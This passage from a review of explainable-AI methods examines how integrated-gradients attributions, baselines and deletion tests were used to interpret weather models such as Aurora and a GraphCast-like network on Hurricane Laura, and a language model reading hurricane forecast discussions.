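Aurora moves forward in six-hour steps, and the tool can trace a later forecast back to the original input. As the lead time grew, the patches near Zurich weakened and stronger ones appeared over western France and northern Spain. Wind maps showed a steady flow from there towards Zurich, so the network's forecast may depend on the air that will arrive. Air moving at 15 metres per second covers roughly 650 km in 12 hours, which is about the distance from western France to Zurich.

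Koprolin and colleagues call the pattern plausible but warn that visual agreement doesn't prove a physical mechanism. RISE supports the first map, but they couldn't use it to check the upstream shift in the longer forecasts because it would have taken too many runs. A meteorologist could calculate where the air over Zurich came from and compare its path with the heatmaps. A more direct test would be to change the humidity over western France in the input and see whether the 12-hour forecast for Zurich changes while the six-hour forecast doesn't.

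The attributions nearly satisfied completeness. In nine test cases, their sum was within about 1% of the change in output, except for one target at a single point, where the gap was 3%. These sums include both of the successive atmospheric states that Aurora takes as input, but the maps show only the later one, so adding up the values on a map won't give the change in the forecast.

The same tests suggest that positive and negative attributions mostly cancel. Koprolin and colleagues also report each gap as a percentage of the attributions' "energy". If this means the sum of their absolute values, that sum was about 17 times the net change in output for the main winter test over the Alps, and about 1,000 times for the target at a single point. Some cancellation is expected with a blurred baseline, because the input is above its blurred copy in some places and below it in others. But even a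 prominent patch can have little to do with the net change, since other patches may offset it.

Koprolin and colleagues also replaced all of Aurora's weights with random numbers, for three targets and five random seeds. The attributions shrank to almost nothing in all 15 runs. This shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, though the test is easy to pass if a random network barely responds to its input.

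### Hurricane Laura in a graph network

Lucatelli and colleagues released GNN-VIEW in October 2026 to explain weather and ocean models built as graphs. In these models, grid points pass their data to a coarser mesh of nodes, the nodes exchange information along connecting lines, and the result goes back to the grid. They demonstrated it on a network similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees.

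The forecast is for 12:00 UTC on 27 August 2020, six hours after Hurricane Laura struck the US coast as a Category 4 storm. The network received the states at 00:00 and 06:00, when the storm was at its strongest, and had to predict its collapse over land. Lucatelli and colleagues explained the network's predictions of lower-atmosphere temperature and six-hour rainfall at one inland grid point. The network predicted the temperature well and the rainfall poorly. They ranked the 166 input fields by their share of the attribution, using climatology as the baseline.

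For temperature, the same field six hours earlier dominated the ranking, and the heatmap was compact and centred on the target. For rainfall, the ranking was almost flat. Temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces) at high altitudes came first, moisture and wind were marginal, and earlier rainfall wasn't in the top ten. Lucatelli and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that the network, with its coarse grid, relies on correlations between rain and the large-scale circulation instead of the processes that produce rain.

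The comparison can't show that this reliance caused the error, because the two targets are different variables and the network also predicts them with different accuracy. If the inputs rank in the same order when the network predicts rainfall correctly, the ranking doesn't explain the error. Attributions for a set of accurate rainfall forecasts would show whether the order is the same.

The baseline is another possible explanation. If Lucatelli and colleagues normalised each field with a single global mean, high-altitude temperature and geopotential over Louisiana in August would be far from the baseline even on days without a hurricane. That could help put them at the top of the ranking.

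Lucatelli and colleagues tested the attributions more thoroughly than most. Besides the hurricane, they used 50 targets chosen at random and the 50 that the network had predicted worst. They allowed at most ten of the worst from any one family of variables, since otherwise vertical air motion high in the atmosphere would have taken many of the places. They then ran three deletion tests, replacing inputs with their training means:

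1. They removed single values, starting with the largest attributions, and measured how far the prediction moved. For comparison, they removed values at random and in order of the size of the input fields.
2. They removed whole fields in order of attribution share, with similar comparisons.
3. They removed each of the 166 fields alone and checked whether the change in the prediction matched the field's attribution share better than it matched the size of the field.

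They always kept the target variable's value at the target point from six hours earlier. The network copies this value directly to its output, so deleting it would make any ranking that put it first look good.

In both sets of 50, the attributions identified the fields that moved the prediction, and did so better than input size did. The El Niño heatmaps lacked this comparison with input size as a control. The tests also replaced inputs with the same values used as the baseline, which avoids the mismatch in the tests by Bommer and colleagues but also means the tests can't reveal a poor baseline. If high-altitude temperature ranks first only because it is far from a global mean, replacing it with that mean will also move the prediction a lot.

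Input times gradient did well in the same tests, which is another sign that this network is close to linear over six hours. GNN-VIEW offers input times gradient for quick results and integrated gradients for more accurate ones.

Both methods also passed a test with random weights. Heatmaps from five randomised networks resembled one another more than they resembled those from the trained network. The heatmaps had almost no correlation with the input maps, although fields with larger values tended to rank higher.

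GNN-VIEW did expose definite faults in an ocean model, through a plot of the model's graph rather than through attribution. Lucatelli and colleagues found points in the Kara Sea with no connection to the mesh, a line running across Wales, and a Baltic Sea cut off from the rest of the ocean. Such errors need no interpretation, and a developer can find them before training the network.

### What a network reads in a hurricane discussion

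Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center write a short discussion of every active storm, explaining their reasoning about how it will develop. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, tested whether this text helps a network predict changes in a storm's maximum wind. They trained on storms from 2002–2019 and tested on storms from 2022–2023. Adding the discussions to 13 numerical predictors, such as wind shear and the storm's current strength, reduced the average error in 24-hour forecasts from 9.89 to 8.90 knots.

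To see which words mattered, Azizi and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the predicted change in wind. A language network turns each piece of a word into a vector. Their baseline replaces all these vectors with the vector for the filler symbol used to pad short texts, and leaves the numerical predictors unchanged. They summed the signed attributions of the pieces to score each word, and summed the word scores to score each three-word phrase.

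A full-length discussion made of filler is an unrealistic input, as Azizi and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that it isn't the same as having no text. Some cases in the training data had no discussion, and for those the network received zeros in place of the encoded text. The zeros can't serve as a baseline for single words, because they enter the network after the words have been combined. But comparing the network's output for the zeros with its output for the filler would show whether filler has the same effect as a missing discussion.

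Azizi and colleagues made 39 heatmaps and checked completeness for each. They started most of them with 128 steps and doubled the number until the gap was within about 0.2 knots plus 1% of the change in output, or until they reached 8,192 steps. Thirty-three maps met this tolerance, and the other six still had gaps of 0.3 to 0.7 knots. Thousands of steps were therefore not always enough for this language network, while four were usually enough for the six-hour weather forecasts in GNN-VIEW.

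They discuss three storms in detail:

| Storm | Observed change in 24 hours | Prediction explained | Phrases that raised it | Phrases that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian, discussion 10 | +30 knots | +26.1 knots | "support rapid intensification" | Mentions of an earlier measurement in the storm's centre |
| Agatha, discussion 9 | −25 knots | −0.5 knots | "strengthening up until" | "agatha makes landfall" |
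| Madeline, discussion 7 | −15 knots | −7.1 knots | "vertical wind shear" | "convection will cease" |

For Ian, the network used only the text and came close to the right answer. The phrases most important to its prediction come from a passage about other forecasting tools, which predicted that the storm would strengthen quickly. The network may therefore be repeating a forecast already in the text. That would be a reasonable use of the discussion, but it would show nothing new about hurricanes. Azizi and colleagues warn that the text can include the official intensity forecast, and that forecasters issue it at least three hours after the time of the numerical data.

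Agatha's map is one of the six that failed the completeness check. The discussion predicted strengthening until landfall and rapid weakening afterwards, and the network apparently gave the two about equal weight. "Very warm waters" had a negative attribution, although warm water feeds hurricanes. In Madeline's map, wind shear had a positive attribution, although it usually weakens hurricanes. "Madeline might intensify" had a negative one, which may be sensible, because a forecaster who writes "might" is often expressing doubt. The attributions for warm water and wind shear show that a phrase's attribution in one discussion isn't a general rule about the weather.

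The maps also don't explain why the text helped in one case and hurt in another. Azizi and colleagues averaged five networks to make their forecasts but explained only one of them. For Agatha, adding the text improved the average forecast from +2.5 to −8.4 knots, while the explained network predicted hardly any change. For Madeline, the text worsened the average forecast from −7.8 to −3.4 knots, but the explained network predicted −7.1, close to the average forecast without text.

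Full stops often got large attributions too. Azizi and colleagues leave them out of the ranked lists of words, and the maps omit the special symbols that mark the start and end of the text. The attributions of the visible words therefore don't add up to the prediction's change from the baseline. A language network may gather information about a whole sentence at its full stop, but the attributions can't show whether this one did.

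Removing parts of the text gives better evidence about its role. In networks that used only the discussions, hiding all the numbers lowered the share of variance explained by about 0.01, from an average of 0.50. Removing sentences with words about intensity lowered it by 0.36. This supports the general impression from the heatmaps that such words drive the predictions. The test is imprecise because removing sentences also shortens the text and can bring later passages within the network's limit of 512 word pieces.

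### Known physics, possible faults and new findings

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists three aims of explanation: building trust, finding errors and learning about the atmosphere. The findings fall roughly under these aims.

| Finding | Kind | Evidence besides the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Vorticity matters more for rain towards 12 hours | Known physics | Meteorological theory |
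| Deep soil moisture matters more for heat at longer lead times | Known physics | Earlier research on soils |
| El Niño forecasts rely on the tropical Pacific | Known physics | Earlier knowledge of El Niño |
| Humidity over Zurich depends on air farther upstream at longer lead times | Known physics | Wind maps |
| Words about intensity drive hurricane forecasts | Expected | Removing sentences |
| Sea-ice classes depend on longitude | Possible fault | None beyond other attribution methods |
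| Rain forecast for Laura relied on the large-scale circulation | Possible fault | Deletion tests of the attributions, but not of the hypothesis |
| Abrupt changes in importance reveal connected soil water | Possibly new | Comparison with streamflow |
| Daily rainfall in certain regions reveals warming | New | Occlusion and observed rainfall |

Matches with known physics are the most common result and the hardest to evaluate. A researcher who sees the expected pattern has little reason to look further, but one who sees a strange pattern may try another baseline or leave the heatmap out. The published matches could therefore make networks seem to rely on known physics more than they do. A match is more convincing if the researchers state the expected pattern before computing the heatmap, or show that a poorly trained network doesn't produce the same pattern.

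Researchers now seem to state their baselines more often than they did in 2022, when Mamalakis and colleagues complained that users rarely did. Nine of the projects from 2022 onwards do so. The El Niño and severe-weather studies, Lucatelli and colleagues and Essafouri and colleagues use a mean state. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues and the RainPro-8 study use a state chosen to give a neutral or near-zero output. Of the other three, one uses a blurred input, one a filler text and one a sample of the data. This is a small group, and stating a baseline is easier than justifying it. Koprolin and colleagues leave other baselines to future work, and neither Lucatelli and colleagues nor Azizi and colleagues report results from a second one. The study of global mean temperature remains the clearest example of comparing several baselines.

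Numerical checks are most common in the newest work. All three tools and studies released between July and November 2026 report how closely the attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. Two of them also test networks with random weights, and two remove parts of the input. These checks test how the attributions relate to the network, but they can't confirm the proposed faults. That would require changing the network or its training data and measuring whether the forecasts improve.

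The rainfall study by Ham and colleagues comes closest to a new finding with an independent test, because the network's estimates also followed the warming when it received real observations. But they explained the network mainly with occlusion and used integrated gradients as a cross-check.

According to Higgs and colleagues, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used plain gradients through GraphCast to find changes to the starting state that would reduce its forecast error. The changes cut the error after ten days by 86%. They were also systematic, which suggested errors in the standard reconstruction of past weather. Some of the improvement could come from compensating for GraphCast's own faults, so a stronger test would start a different model from the corrected state.
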